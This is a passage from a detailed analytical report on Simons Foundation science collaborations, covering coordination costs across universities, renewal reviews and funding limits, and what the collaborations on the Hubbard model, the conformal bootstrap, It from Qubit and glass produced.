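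The bootstrap collaboration shared a different kind of tool. Its numerical work depended on SDPB, a program that tests whether a proposed quantum field theory is consistent with basic principles. The user assumes that the theory has certain properties, and the program searches for a contradiction. If it finds one, no theory with those properties exists. Physicists repeat this many times to narrow down which theories could exist. David Simmons-Duffin wrote the original version in 2015. *Scaling the semidefinite program solver SDPB* (2019) describes how he and Walter Landry rewrote it to run on hundreds of processor cores across several machines, which made much larger problems practical.

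Software like this is a good use of a collaboration's money, because every group benefits but no single group has much reason to pay for it. Under the foundation's general rules, a grantee who announces new software in a publication should release the source code or a working copy, which helps a little.

### The cost of working across universities

There is reasonable evidence that collaboration between universities creates burdens that do not appear in a budget. Most of this evidence comes from Jonathon Cummings and Sara Kiesler, who studied teams funded by the US National Science Foundation (NSF).

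Their 2005 study covered 62 collaborations from an NSF programme in 1998 and 1999 (abstract in NESCent's *Selected Papers on The Science of Science*). They tested whether having PIs from more disciplines or more universities hurt a project. Projects with more disciplines had as many reported good outcomes as the others, but projects with more universities had significantly fewer. Coordination methods that brought people together in person reduced the damage somewhat.

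The larger study, *Coordination costs and project outcomes in multi-university collaborations* (Cummings and Kiesler, 2007), covered 491 NSF collaborations. The outcomes included new knowledge, new tools and the training of students. Projects did better when the investigators divided responsibility for tasks clearly and passed knowledge to each other. But projects with more universities did less of this coordination and had fewer outcomes. Cummings and Kiesler found that the lack of coordination could account for the difference in outcomes.

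That is encouraging for a director, since it suggests that distance does harm mainly by discouraging people from organising themselves, which a team can decide to do anyway. But the evidence has clear limits. The researchers reported their own outcomes, and it is hard to tell a deep theorem from a minor one in a survey. Nobody assigned teams to one university or several at random, so those spread over many may have differed from the start. Some may have formed mainly because a funder liked the idea. The projects were also largely in computing and related fields, and mathematicians may need less coordination than people building a system together.

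A later study, *Group Heterogeneity Increases the Risks of Large Group Size* (Cummings, Kiesler and colleagues, 2013), counted the publications and citations of 549 research groups instead of relying on researchers' own reports. It counted them before the groups' projects started and again five to nine years later. Larger groups produced more, but each additional member added less when the group included more disciplines or institutions. Unlike the 2005 study, this one found a disadvantage to mixing disciplines, so it would be rash to tell a team that doing so is harmless.

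*Collaborative Dynamics of Distributed Science Teams* (Cummings, 2010) collects earlier research findings on why working far apart makes collaboration harder. People who work apart talk informally less often and know less about what their collaborators are doing. Work takes longer, misunderstandings are more common, and local matters distract people from the joint project.

He was also starting to look at differences between institutions, such as which journals count, how promotion works, when people teach, and who gets credit as an author. Authorship could easily cause trouble in a Simons Collaboration that crosses fields. Mathematicians usually list authors alphabetically, while many other scientists put the main contributor first, so the same joint paper can help one postdoc's career and do little for another's. It would be sensible to agree on how to list authors before anyone writes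 a paper.

MPS does not require more than one university, so a team pays these costs by choice. Each additional university should bring someone the team cannot do without, not just make the collaboration look more impressive.

### Small teams and new ideas

Some researchers worry that large teams are worse at producing new ideas, however well they coordinate. The best-known evidence is *Large teams develop and small teams disrupt science and technology* (Wu, Wang and Evans, 2019), a study of more than 65 million papers, patents and software products from 1954 to 2014.

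They measured how "disruptive" a paper was by looking at what later papers cited. A later paper counts as plus one if it cites the new paper but not the older work the new paper built on, because the new paper has then replaced that work. It counts as minus one if it cites both, because the new paper has then developed the older work, and as zero if it cites only the older work. The score is the average, so it runs from minus one to plus one. For example, if six later papers cite only the new paper, two cite both and two cite only the older work, the score is (6 − 2) / 10, or 0.4.

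Wu, Wang and Evans found that larger teams had lower disruption scores. A single-author paper was as likely as a five-author paper to be among the most cited 5 percent, but 72 percent more likely to be among the most disruptive 5 percent. Most of the pattern remained when they compared the same people in smaller and larger teams, so it was not just that different scientists prefer different team sizes.

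In *The disruption index suffers from citation inflation*, Alexander Petersen, Felber Arroyave and Fabio Pammolli (2025) found serious problems with the measure. Papers now have much longer reference lists than they used to. A later paper with a long list is more likely to cite both a new paper and the older work behind it, which lowers the new paper's score even if it is just as original. In their reanalysis the link between team size and disruption was very small, and it turned positive for teams of eight or more authors.

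Vincent Holst and colleagues describe another flaw in the score in *Dataset artefacts are the hidden drivers of the declining disruptiveness in science* (2024). A paper whose references are missing from the database can get the maximum score, because the database can't count later papers as citing those references. Holst and colleagues attribute a reported decline in disruptiveness over time to this flaw. The finding about team size is separate, but the flaw is still a good reason to distrust small differences in the score.

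Even if Wu, Wang and Evans were right, their result would apply only loosely to Simons Collaborations. They measured team size by the number of authors on a paper, and a collaboration with ten PIs does not write papers with all ten as authors. Mathematicians and theoretical physicists often write in twos and threes, so a collaboration is closer to a collection of small teams that know each other. At most, the result is a reason not to push everyone into one joint project or insist on papers with authors from every group. The budget is a stronger reason than this result for a director to have fewer PIs.

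The evidence on distance is more directly relevant. *Remote collaboration fuses fewer breakthrough ideas* (Yiling Lin, Carl Benedikt Frey and Lingfei Wu, 2023) examined 20 million papers and 4 million patents from 1960 to 2020 and found that teams spread across different places were less likely to produce disruptive work than teams in one place. Members of the spread-out teams tended to share technical tasks, such as analysing data, while people in the same place were more likely to think up the research together. The study uses the same kind of disruption score, so the same doubts apply to its main result. The finding about shared tasks does not depend on the score, and it matters more for theorists, whose work is mostly thinking things up. A team with a travel budget of $10,000 for each group could send two people to work at the same blackboard for a month instead of sending everybody to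 one more conference.

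## The fourth-year review and the end of funding

The fourth-year review, held at the team's annual meeting, is an MPS collaboration's one formal chance to win more money. The Simons Foundation will not consider funding beyond the seventh year. The team can extend the grant once, by 12 months, into an eighth year, but only if it has saved enough to pay for it.

According to Carleton University, the review assesses the collaboration's scientific impact, which is not quite the same as whether the team met its goals. This helps a team that changed course and found something better, and hurts one that did exactly what it promised but produced results few people cared about.

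The foundation tells applicants little about what they must submit for the review or who decides. The collaboration's director reports every year, so there should be about three reports by then, plus the talks at the annual meeting. The Simons Foundation's 2025 booklet lists six MPS staff, four of whom handle events and administration. The other two are the division's director, Yuri Tschinkel, and Gregory Gabadadze, a physicist. There is also a seven-member scientific advisory board, listed under mathematics and theoretical physics. Presumably some of these nine people judge the reviews, perhaps with outside specialists. The board has no heading for computer science, although the programme covers it, so a collaboration director in that field should ask who the judges will be.

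The foundation was more explicit in its Collaboration on Plasticity and the Aging Brain, which studies why some brains age better than others. The Simons Foundation's *SCPAB Research Awards* invited the groups funded in 2020 to apply for two more years after their first three. Each group sent a two-page report on progress towards its original aims and a two-page plan, and each investigator added a budget and a paragraph on their own part. The rate was $250,000 a year for each investigator, or $375,000 for someone on several projects. The foundation judged the projects separately, so it could drop one and keep the rest.

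The timetable also gave laboratories more notice. Applications closed on 1 February 2023, the foundation planned to answer on 4 April, and the new money started on 1 November, so a laboratory that lost its funding would have had almost seven months to prepare. An MPS team may get about three months. For example, the Simons Collaboration on Arithmetic Geometry, Number Theory, and Computation learned of its renewal in May 2021, and its first four years of funding were due to end that summer, according to the team's *The Simons Foundation Renews the Collaboration*.

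A decision in May comes too late for that year's postdoc hiring. Suppose a team starts in September 2026 and hears in May 2030 that it has three more years of funding. If it waits for the decision before advertising, the new postdocs will arrive in September 2031, and their three-year contracts will end in August 2034, a year after the renewal does. The 12-month extension covers that gap if the team has saved enough to pay a year of salaries. To avoid depending on the extension, a director could advertise in the winter before the decision, provided a university agrees to pay the salaries if the foundation doesn't renew the grant.

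### Whether any team has failed

The perfect record of the eight past MPS collaborations would mean little if the Simons Foundation had left failures off its list. The early years can be checked against the foundation's count of 10 collaborations in about 2017. Seven of the eight had started by the end of 2016, and Origins of Life, the Global Brain, and Ocean Processes and Ecology make ten. If those were the ten, the list omits no early failures.

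Later collaborations are harder to trace because the foundation does not routinely announce renewals. At least eight began from 2018 to 2022.

| Collaboration | First year | Sign of funding after the fourth year |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden Symmetries and Fusion Energy | 2018 | Credited in the foundation's 2024 annual report |
| Localization of Waves | 2018 | Named in the foundation's 2025 annual report |
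| Ultra-Quantum Matter | 2019 | A payment to Harvard listed under 2025 |
| Wave Turbulence | 2019 | An annual meeting in December 2026 |
| Theory of Algorithmic Fairness | 2020 | On the foundation's list in November 2026 |
| Learning the Universe | 2021 | Unclear |
| Global Categorical Symmetries | 2021 | Unclear |
| New Structures in Low-Dimensional Topology | 2022 | A three-year renewal |

The annual reports, Simons Foundation (2025) and Simons Foundation (2026), are weaker evidence because they praise the work without mentioning a renewal. Their praise suggests the projects were not cut, but funders also praise projects that have ended. The Harvard payment and the wave turbulence meeting are better evidence. The payment came about six years after the start, and the Simons Foundation's *Mathematics & Physical Sciences* page lists the meeting for 3–4 December 2026. A seven-year grant that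 started in 2019 would end in 2026, so the wave turbulence team may already be using its extra 12 months.

Only the last row has a published sum. Aaron Lauda, a mathematician at the University of Southern California (USC), directs a collaboration on three- and four-dimensional spaces and the knots that help mathematicians tell them apart. The Simons Foundation's *Foundation Announces the Simons Collaboration on New Structures in Low-Dimensional Topology* (2022) announced the collaboration, and USC Dornsife's *Unlocking the Secrets of a 4D Cosmos* gave the first grant as $8 million over four years. In November 2026, USC Dornsife's *Knots, quantum computing and AI* reported a renewal of $6 million over three years. The renewal keeps the rate at $2 million a year, the maximum, and brings the total to $14 million. The arithmetic geometry team also got $6 million for three years. The foundation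 could have given either team less than three years, but did not.

That makes 11 fairly clear passes (the eight past collaborations, Lauda's, ultra-quantum matter and wave turbulence) and no known refusals. If the foundation refused a quarter of teams at random, the chance of 11 passes in a row would be about 4 percent (0.75^11). If it refused one in ten, the chance would be 31 percent. So the review is probably not severe, but an occasional refusal would fit the record. The record may also overstate the pass rate for the later teams, because a team that lost its funding would leave fewer traces.

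High renewal rates are common for large grants. The Current's *UC Santa Barbara Researchers to Collaborate in Three of NSF's Quantum Leap* (2026) reported that a $290 million NSF round funded five existing quantum institutes and three new ones. The NSF had started only five before that, so apparently all of them were renewed. Ordinary grants are much harder to renew. The chance of renewing a standard project grant from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the US government's main funder of medical research, starts at about 30 percent, according to José Luis Ricón's blog Nintil.

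### The nine years of the Many Electron Problem

The foundation dates the Many Electron Problem collaboration to 2014–2023 and doesn't explain why it ran longer than the present rules allow. Under those rules, a collaboration that started in 2014 would end in 2021 after seven years, or in 2022 with the 12-month extension.

The foundation may have had looser rules in 2014, when Jim Simons still imagined collaborations of ten years or more. But Algorithms and Geometry started in the same year and ended in 2021, on schedule. The collaboration may also have received special treatment, since its director, Andrew Millis, worked for the foundation. The 2023 date could also be a mistake, since the same web page wrongly lists the physicists of It from Qubit as the investigators on mirror symmetry. An applicant should not treat the nine years as a precedent.

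### Should the review be easy to pass?

A lenient review gives a team time to fail at something before it succeeds. If the review is in the spring of the fourth year, postdocs who arrived a year after the start have had about two and a half years to work, and a good mathematics paper can take that long to write. A strict reviewer would mostly be judging work that the PIs had begun before the grant.

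The best-known evidence for leniency comes from medical research. *Incentives and Creativity* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso, 2011) studied scientists funded by the Howard Hughes Medical Institute (HHMI), a private American organisation that funds people instead of projects and tolerates early failure. It compared how output changed over time for 73 investigators appointed from 1993 to 1995 and for 393 NIH-funded scientists who had won prizes early in their careers. Because HHMI had not chosen people at random, the comparison gave more weight to the prizewinners whose records looked most like those of HHMI appointees.

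Appointment as an HHMI investigator was associated with 39 percent more papers, and 96 percent more papers in the top 1 percent by citations. Investigators also published 35 percent more papers that were cited less than their own least-cited paper from before the appointment. If HHMI had merely picked stars who went on doing what they were good at, there would be no obvious reason for these failures to increase.

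Ricón examined the study in detail on Nintil and was not convinced by the headline figure. The 96 percent comes from a method that, according to the study itself, is more easily misled by trends that began before the appointment. The study's alternative method gave 43 percent. The HHMI scientists were also well ahead before appointment, with an average of 2.28 times as many top 1 percent papers as the comparison group. By the end of their careers the ratio was 2.65, a much smaller change than the headline figure suggests.

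Matching people on their records can't remove this difference entirely, because HHMI also interviewed candidates and could see things publication counts miss. Azoulay and his co-authors' model could explain only 16 percent of the variation in who was appointed. If HHMI was good at spotting people about to do great work, the prizewinners with equally good records would include more who had been lucky, and whose work would decline afterwards whether or not HHMI's funding helped the people it appointed. Ricón thinks the data are compatible with a real effect but too weak for strong conclusions, which seems right.

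The study is also hard to apply to a Simons Collaboration. HHMI gave its scientists more money, time, freedom and prestige together, so nobody can tell how much of the effect came from the gentle review. HHMI funded individual biologists rather than teams of mathematicians.

The biggest difference from HHMI is that the Simons Foundation stops funding a team after seven years, however well it does. At the first review, HHMI was lax and looked mainly for new projects with uncertain payoffs, but its second review was much more sensitive to performance. More than 80 percent of investigators were renewed, for a median of 16 years of support. HHMI scientists therefore had time to fail early and a strong reason to succeed later, whereas Simons teams have the early freedom without the later incentive.

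There is also a theoretical case for being strict. Ricón describes a model by Vilkkumaa and colleagues (2015) in which a funder gets the most breakthroughs by starting many projects and stopping the unpromising ones early. He objects that the model treats the pool of projects as fixed, when researchers who expect a funder to cut them off quickly will stop proposing slow, risky projects. This is a good objection for a funder known to be strict, but a weaker one for a funder that occasionally refuses to continue a project after four years, which is already a long time for a grant.

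The cost of never refusing a renewal is easier to calculate, since four renewals at $6 million cost as much as three new collaborations at $8 million. The foundation turns away many teams at the letter stage, and the weakest collaboration in its fourth year is probably not always a better use of the money than the best of those teams. A funder that wants to be lenient could still refuse the weakest one in ten.

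The format of the review encourages teams to declare success, though leniency reduces that pressure. Lauda and Sergei Gukov of the California Institute of Technology organised the fourth-year meeting described in the Simons Foundation's *2026 Simons Collaboration on New Structures in Low-Dimensional Topology Annual Meeting*. This is normal for a scientific conference, but it means the people under review helped choose what the reviewers would hear. Few organisers would give an hour to an approach that didn't work. A reviewer could counter this by asking each team for a page on what it had abandoned and why, and telling the team in advance that an empty page would count against it.

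### The case for stopping at seven years

A fixed end date frees money for new problems without anyone having to say that an old team has failed. It also keeps the foundation from gradually acquiring permanent institutes that nobody planned.

It also limits drift. A team that wants to survive indefinitely will keep finding new reasons to exist, and these tend to follow fashion. USC's account of Lauda's first grant was about the shape of a four-dimensional universe, while its account of the renewal is about quantum computing and AI. The change may only reflect what a press office thinks people want to read, and the mathematics of knots does have links to quantum computing. But a team that had to win a third and fourth renewal would have good reason to shift its research toward the topics the press office emphasizes.

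One argument against a hard stop is that it treats success and failure alike. Even if a team is close to proving a major theorem in its seventh year, the foundation will not consider more money. The foundation's 2024 annual report says of several advances it supported that "None of these advances happened in six months", and one could similarly argue that some advances need more than seven years. A stop also breaks up groups whose members spent years learning each other's methods, which is a large loss when the grant was meant to bring them together.

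Some evidence suggests a fixed time limit does less harm than one might expect. The NIH Director's Pioneer Award also funds exceptional scientists with few conditions, but only for five years. In an evaluation of 35 winners from 2004 to 2006, 94 experts rated 1,923 papers by these scientists and several comparison groups. The Pioneers' work did about as well as that of HHMI investigators, who could expect far longer support. But the Pioneers were not a random sample, and by most measures their awards produced less per dollar than ordinary grants would have.

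In interviews for an earlier report, six of 21 Pioneers said that their project had failed. Grantees rarely admit this so readily. The Pioneers may have done so partly because they had no renewal to lose, which would be an argument for having no fourth-year review.

The foundation has tried a compromise in its *Targeted Grants to Institutes* programme, which gives research institutes up to $750,000 over three years. It never renews these grants, but an institute may apply for a new one. Members of a finished MPS collaboration can similarly join a new letter of intent, but they need a new problem that has recently opened up, not another three years on the old one.

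### After the money ends

Mathematicians need very little to continue their research. "In math, all we typically need is a paper and pencil," Lauda told USC when he won his first grant. When a collaboration ends, they mostly lose the postdoc jobs, the regular meetings and the people who maintain the software.

HHMI gives investigators who fail a renewal two years of funding to wind down. MPS has no equivalent except the 12-month extension. A director can create a similar wind-down period by offering no new three-year contracts after the fifth year and spending the savings on the people already there. This means somewhat less research in the sixth and seventh years, but otherwise the last postdocs may have to look for new jobs before they have published anything.

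The end of funding is less disruptive for some teams because the foundation takes over part of their work. Its in-house centre for computational quantum physics, at the Flatiron Institute in New York, drew heavily on the Many Electron collaboration. Antoine Georges, one of the collaboration's group leaders, became the centre's director, and Millis became co-director. Their subject therefore had a permanent base whatever happened to the grant. Few other teams can expect this, since the foundation has only a handful of such centres.

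For most members, the next step is an individual grant. By 2025, Leonardo Rastelli, who directed the bootstrap collaboration, had received another five years of funding as a Simons Investigator. It came from Simons Foundation International, a separate foundation in Bermuda with the same mission. This individual funding doesn't replace the collaboration's shared budget.

In 2024, the year the arithmetic geometry team's funding ended, Simons Foundation International made grants to two of the team's PIs, Andrew Sutherland at MIT and John Voight, to sustain Magma, a program for calculations in algebra and number theory. The grants pay for long-term staff, research fellows, visitors and meetings. Voight has moved from Dartmouth College, a short journey from the rest of the team, to the University of Sydney, where he leads the Magma group.

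Magma had its own users and its own Simons funding long before the collaboration ended. A team whose software has no users or funding of its own needs another plan. One option is the foundation's award for research professors who build scientific software, which pays for new long-term posts in university departments. Its second call drew only 13 letters of intent, six of which led to full proposals. Since the university has to create the post, a director who wants one for the collaboration's programmer would do well to raise it with the department soon after the renewal.

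## What finished collaborations produced, and how much the grants explain

Two of the finished MPS collaborations, on the many-electron problem and the non-perturbative bootstrap, produced numerical results that outsiders can compare with earlier ones. Two others, It from Qubit and Cracking the Glass Problem, mostly produced new ways of thinking, which are harder to judge.

### Electrons on a chessboard

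The Many Electron Problem collaboration set out to find new ways to calculate how large numbers of interacting electrons behave. The Simons Foundation says the aim was to "revolutionize" calculations about the molecules and solids of chemistry, physics and everyday life. Much of the work, though, was on the Hubbard model, an imaginary solid that is one of the simplest systems with the main difficulty of a real solid.

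In the Hubbard model, electrons sit on the squares of an endless chessboard. A square can hold one electron, or two if their spins are opposite. (Spin makes each electron a tiny magnet that points up or down.) Electrons lower their energy by hopping to neighbouring squares, and a number called t sets how much they gain. Two electrons on the same square repel each other, which costs an energy U. Roughly, then:

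energy = −t × (hopping between neighbouring squares) + U × (number of doubly occupied squares)

The task is to find the state of all the electrons with the lowest energy, called the ground state.

Physicists care about this model because it may explain the cuprates, copper-oxide materials that carry electricity without resistance at unusually high temperatures. When there is one electron per square on average, called half filling, and the repulsion is strong, the spins alternate up and down like the colours of a chessboard. Removing some electrons, called doping, leaves holes that disturb this pattern as they move. Cuprates superconduct when doped, so physicists are mainly interested in the doped model.

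It is also the hard one, because each square has four possible states (empty, one up, one down, or both), so even a 10 by 10 board has 4^100 combinations, about 10^60. No computer can go through that many, so every practical method takes some shortcut. A physicist using a single method can usually estimate its random errors but has no good way to see the bias from the shortcut.

The collaboration responded by running rival methods on the same problems. *Solutions of the Two Dimensional Hubbard Model* (LeBlanc, Antipov and colleagues, 2015) compared nine methods. Some build an approximate quantum state for the whole board, some treat a small patch accurately and the rest roughly, and some add up a long series of corrections. The 25 physicists and chemists who wrote the paper signed it as the Simons Collaboration on the Many-Electron Problem and released it in May 2015, the year after the funding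 began. Where possible, they estimated each answer for an infinite board, because comparing results from boards of different sizes would mean little.

The table gives six of their energies per square for strong repulsion (U = 8t), in units of t. The last two rows come from finite boards.

| Method | Half filling | One electron in eight removed |
|---|---|---|
| Auxiliary-field quantum Monte Carlo | −0.5247 | −0.766 |
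| Density matrix renormalization group (DMRG) | −0.5241 | −0.759 |
| Density matrix embedding | −0.5234 | −0.749 |
| Fixed-node Monte Carlo | −0.5232 | −0.749 |
| Coupled cluster | −0.5191 | −0.712 |
| Projected Hartree–Fock | −0.5169 | −0.709 |

At half filling, the first four methods differ by less than 0.002t. In the doped case they differ by 0.017t, and the last two methods are far off. At half filling with weaker repulsion (U = 4t), the first three methods agree even more closely, giving −0.8603, −0.8605 and −0.8604.

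LeBlanc and colleagues counted a result as established if two or more methods agreed within reasonable error bars. By that rule they had settled much of the model, but not the doped region that matters for cuprates, where several quite different states have almost the same energy. They also reported that comparing each method's results with the others' had led to "substantial improvements" in several cases.

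### Stripes, and whether the model superconducts

Zheng, Chung and colleagues (2017), in *Stripe order in the underdoped region of the two-dimensional Hubbard model*, returned to the hardest case, with one electron in eight removed and U = 8t. They used four methods and about 100 combinations of board shape and edge conditions, since a small board favours whatever patterns fit it. They also checked the methods against each other. DMRG is very accurate on narrow strips but cannot handle wide ones. The Monte Carlo method can handle wide boards, but its shortcut introduces a bias. They measured the bias by running both on the same narrow strip, and ran Monte Carlo on wider boards to find how much the narrowness mattered.

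All four methods found the same kind of ground state, in which the holes gather in parallel stripes and the up-down pattern of spins flips across each stripe. The four energies all fell within −0.767 ± 0.004t, which Zheng and colleagues called a ten-fold improvement on the 2015 comparison. Judging by the table above, that seems generous, since the 2017 energies lie in a band 0.008t wide, while the 2015 energies spanned 0.017t for the best four methods and 0.057t for all six.

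Zheng and colleagues also estimated that a uniform superconducting state, without stripes, had an energy about 0.01t higher, which ruled it out as the model's lowest-energy state. The lowest-energy stripes were eight squares apart, though spacings from five to eight had nearly the same energy. In real cuprates at this doping the spacing is about 4.3 squares. They concluded that the model leaves out something that matters in the real materials, perhaps repulsion between electrons on different squares.

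Stripes can coexist with superconductivity, so the 2017 result did not settle whether the model superconducts. Qin, Chung and colleagues tested that directly in *Absence of superconductivity in the pure two-dimensional Hubbard model* (2019). Electrons in a superconductor form pairs. The team added an artificial field that encourages pairing, measured the response on boards of several sizes, and worked out what would remain on an infinite board as the field shrank to zero. They first tried this procedure on a magnetic pattern whose strength they already knew, and got the correct value of 0.236. For pairing they got 0.003, with an uncertainty of 0.006, which is indistinguishable from zero.

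Qin and colleagues limited their claim to repulsion of about 6t to 8t with 10 to 20 percent of the electrons removed. They pointed out that the model does superconduct when the repulsion is very weak.

This looked settled for a few years. *Absence of superconductivity in the two-dimensional Hubbard model* (2021) reported the same conclusion using a different method, and *Superconducting stripes in the hole-doped three-band Hubbard model* (2023) described a "growing consensus". Attention moved to a version of the model in which electrons can also hop diagonally. Xu, Chung and colleagues found stripes and superconductivity together in that version, in *Coexistence of superconductivity with partially filled stripes in the Hubbard model* (2023). Two of them, Steven White and Shiwei Zhang, had been members of the collaboration.

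The consensus has since weakened. *Superconductivity in the t-t' Hubbard Model from Symmetry-Preserving Neural-Network Quantum States* (2026) lists conflicting results from different methods, including one report of superconductivity in the basic model. In October 2026 another former member, Garnet Chan, and three co-authors published calculations on boards of up to 1,024 squares, using neural networks to represent the quantum state. Chen, Gray and colleagues (2026), in *Extreme competition between stripes and superconductivity in the hole-doped Hubbard model*, found that with one electron in eight removed, three states have nearly the same energy, with differences on the scale of thousandths of t: uniform superconductivity, stripes that superconduct and stripes that don't.

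This result is very recent and may be wrong too. If it is right, the 2017 energy could still be correct, because its margin of 0.004t is wider than the new differences, but the claim that the uniform state lay 0.01t higher would be wrong. Even when several methods agree closely on an energy, researchers can still be wrong about the pattern behind it. A reviewer could reasonably have recorded the ground state as settled in 2020 but would have to record it as an open question today.

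### A line of hydrogen atoms

The collaboration also studied a system closer to real materials. In *Towards the solution of the many-electron problem in real materials* (2017), Motta, Ceperley and colleagues applied more than a dozen methods to an infinite chain of equally spaced hydrogen atoms. The chain is an idealised model, but its electrons repel each other at every distance and move in continuous space, as they do in real materials. Hydrogen has only one electron per atom, which avoids many of the complications of heavier elements.

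They began with ten atoms and a simplified description of each, for which they could calculate the exact answer. The methods agreed with it to about 0.002 Hartree per atom (a Hartree is about 27 electronvolts), a few percent of the energy that binds the chain. For the infinite chain, they combined the strengths of several methods and got an energy of −0.5659 ± 0.0003 Hartree per atom at a spacing of 1.859 Bohr, just under a ten-billionth of a metre. The binding energy is the difference between this and the −0.5 Hartree of a lone hydrogen atom, so the uncertainty is about half a percent of it.

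The comparison also showed where each method stops working. One form of coupled cluster, a standard method in chemistry, was extremely accurate for closely spaced atoms but broke down when the spacing exceeded about 2 Bohr. Someone choosing a method for a new material would find this limit more useful than the energy itself.

In *Ground-state properties of the hydrogen chain* (2019), Motta, Genovese and colleagues then used the same approach to study the chain at different spacings. They found that it can be an insulator or a metal, and that it has several kinds of magnetic order.

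The collaboration therefore did well on the first half of its aim, developing better ways to calculate. It published its benchmark data, so anyone can test a new method against agreed answers. The second half, revolutionising calculations about everyday molecules and solids, was much more ambitious, and results for a row of hydrogen atoms are still a long way from that goal.

### How the bootstrap rules theories out

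The bootstrap collaboration wanted to map the whole space of quantum field theories. Its most easily checked results concern critical points, where a material is about to change from one phase to another. For example, liquid helium starts to flow without friction when it cools to about 2.17 degrees above absolute zero. Close to that temperature, neighbouring parts of the liquid behave alike over longer and longer distances. The distance grows as

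ξ ∝ |T − Tc|^(−ν)

where T is the temperature, Tc is the critical temperature and ν is a critical exponent. Very different materials can share exactly the same exponents, so one calculation can cover all of them.

The usual way to find ν is to simulate a material. The bootstrap instead asks which values are logically possible. Suppose a theory predicts how fluctuations at four points are related. A physicist can calculate this by first combining points 1 and 2, and 3 and 4, or by first combining 1 and 4, and 2 and 3. Both routes must give the same answer. Subtracting one from the other gives an equation of this form:

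F₀ + p₁F₁ + p₂F₂ + … = 0

Each F is a function that comes from one kind of field in the theory. It depends on that field's scaling dimension, which describes how the field's fluctuations weaken with distance. The numbers p₁, p₂ and so on are unknown, but they are squares, so they can't be negative.

Someone guesses a set of scaling dimensions, and a computer searches for a rule that turns each function into a number, such that F₀ becomes 1 and every other function the guess allows becomes zero or more. If it finds such a rule, the left side of the equation adds up to at least 1, so it can't equal zero and the guess is impossible. After many guesses, only a small region of possible values remains. The exponent ν follows from one of the scaling dimensions. Its error bar is then a bound, provided the assumptions about the theory are correct.

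In 2016, the year the grant began, Filip Kos, David Poland, David Simmons-Duffin and Alessandro Vichi used this method to put ν for the helium transition at 0.6719, with an uncertainty of 0.0011. In 2019 Shai Chester and colleagues, including Poland and Simmons-Duffin, got 0.67175, with an uncertainty of 0.00010, which is 11 times smaller. They did this by considering more kinds of field at once, which required new search methods and the faster version of SDPB, the program the collaboration shared.

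The new value also mattered to a dispute about an experiment flown on the Space Shuttle in 1992. Near-weightlessness kept the helium's pressure almost uniform, and the experiment gave 0.6709 with an uncertainty of 0.0001. The bootstrap value is about eight of those error bars away, so something is probably wrong with the experiment or its analysis. A simulation Martin Hasenbusch published in 2019 also disagrees with the experiment, giving 0.67169 with an uncertainty of 0.00007. Without the collaboration, physicists would still have had a precise value, but not a second one from a completely different kind of argument.

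This is modest progress towards a map of every quantum field theory. The method now locates a few important theories very precisely, but most have yet to be mapped.

### What gravity learned from quantum computing

It from Qubit brought together researchers in quantum information and in gravity. Their common ground was holographic duality, which Juan Maldacena discovered in 1997. In this duality, a theory without gravity on the boundary of certain hypothetical universes exactly describes everything that happens inside them, including gravity. It was puzzling that the same fact about the interior seemed to appear in several parts of the boundary at once.

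Quantum information theorists already knew of something similar in quantum computers, which lose information easily. Designers spread each piece of information over many particles so that they can recover it even if some particles are lost. In 2014 Ahmed Almheiri, Xi Dong and Daniel Harlow pointed out that the boundary stores the interior in the same way, as a quantum error-correcting code.

Gravity theorists could then use theorems from quantum information. For example, in 2017 Jordan Cotler, Patrick Hayden and colleagues used a recent result on recovering damaged quantum information to show how part of the boundary can be enough to reconstruct a region of the interior. Hayden directed the collaboration, and Brian Swingle, another co-author, was a PI.

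The most celebrated result, from 2019, concerned black holes, which slowly evaporate by giving off radiation. Stephen Hawking's calculation from the 1970s implied that the entanglement between the radiation and the black hole keeps growing, which would mean that information disappears for good. If information survives, the entanglement has to rise and then fall. Geoffrey Penington, a student of Hayden's, derived the fall from a formula that connects entanglement with geometry. Almheiri, Netta Engelhardt, Donald Marolf (also a PI) and Henry Maxfield did the same in a separate paper.

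Quantum information theorists gained less from the exchange, but they got new families of error-correcting codes modelled on curved space. They also began to study how quickly a system scrambles the information put into it.

Most of the collaboration's own questions remain open. The 2019 calculations show what the entropy of the radiation should be, but not how the information gets out or what someone falling in would see, so physicists still do not know whether black holes have interiors in the ordinary sense. The collaboration also asked whether spacetime emerges from entanglement. There is good evidence that it does in holographic universes, but space in those universes curves differently from space in ours. It is also unknown whether a quantum computer could simulate every physical phenomenon.

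The collaboration's immediate aim was to get the two fields communicating, and it clearly succeeded, since by 2019 gravity theorists were routinely using tools from quantum information. Its ultimate aim was to solve some of the deepest problems in physics, and it made real progress on one of them, the fate of information in black holes.

### A glass problem still uncracked

Sidney Nagel's collaboration built on three existing approaches to glass. One was an exact theory of glass in infinitely many dimensions, where each particle has so many neighbours that their effects average out, which makes the mathematics manageable. In 2014, two years before the grant, Patrick Charbonneau, Jorge Kurchan, Giorgio Parisi, Pierfrancesco Urbani and Francesco Zamponi published the theory's most striking success. They calculated exponents that describe the contacts between tightly packed particles, and the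 values matched simulations in two and three dimensions.

The clearest advance during the grant was a faster way to simulate glass. A liquid close to becoming a glass rearranges itself so slowly that a simulation can't run long enough for it to reach equilibrium. Andrea Ninarello, Ludovic Berthier and Daniele Coslovich (2017) swapped particles of different sizes in the simulation, which can't happen in a real liquid but leads to the same final state. In model liquids they designed for the purpose, this reached equilibrium more than ten billion times faster. Researchers could then study liquids at temperatures as low as those in laboratory experiments. Parisi and Tomás Grigera had already used such swaps in 2001, and the advance was mainly in finding liquids for which they worked so well.

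The new method also started an argument inside the collaboration. Matthieu Wyart and Michael Cates argued in 2017 that if exchanging particles removes most of the slowdown, the slowdown cannot come from large groups of particles having to rearrange together, contrary to one leading theory. Berthier, Giulio Biroli and colleagues disagreed in print in 2019. Wyart, Berthier and Biroli were all PIs.

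This kind of argument is good for science, because two camps had to explain the same new fact. But it fits the collaboration's name poorly. The approaches did not fully agree, and physicists still have no accepted explanation of why a liquid turns into a glass.

Parisi shared the Nobel Prize in Physics in 2021, while the grant was running, but mainly for work he did around 1980. The prize is evidence that the foundation chose a distinguished member, but it isn't evidence of what the grant produced.

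### What would have happened anyway

All four teams did good work, but most of their members would probably have done so without the grant. White invented DMRG in 1992. Chan helped create density matrix embedding in 2012, two years before the Many Electron grant. The bootstrap, the link between gravity and error correction, and the infinite-dimensional theory of glass were also making rapid progress before the grants.

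This is partly a result of the selection criteria. MPS asks for a field with a significant recent development, so it picks fields that are already speeding up. These fields will usually look productive over the next seven years with or without the $14 million. A smaller bias works in the other direction, because some fields will be at a temporary peak when the foundation picks them and will slow down afterwards.

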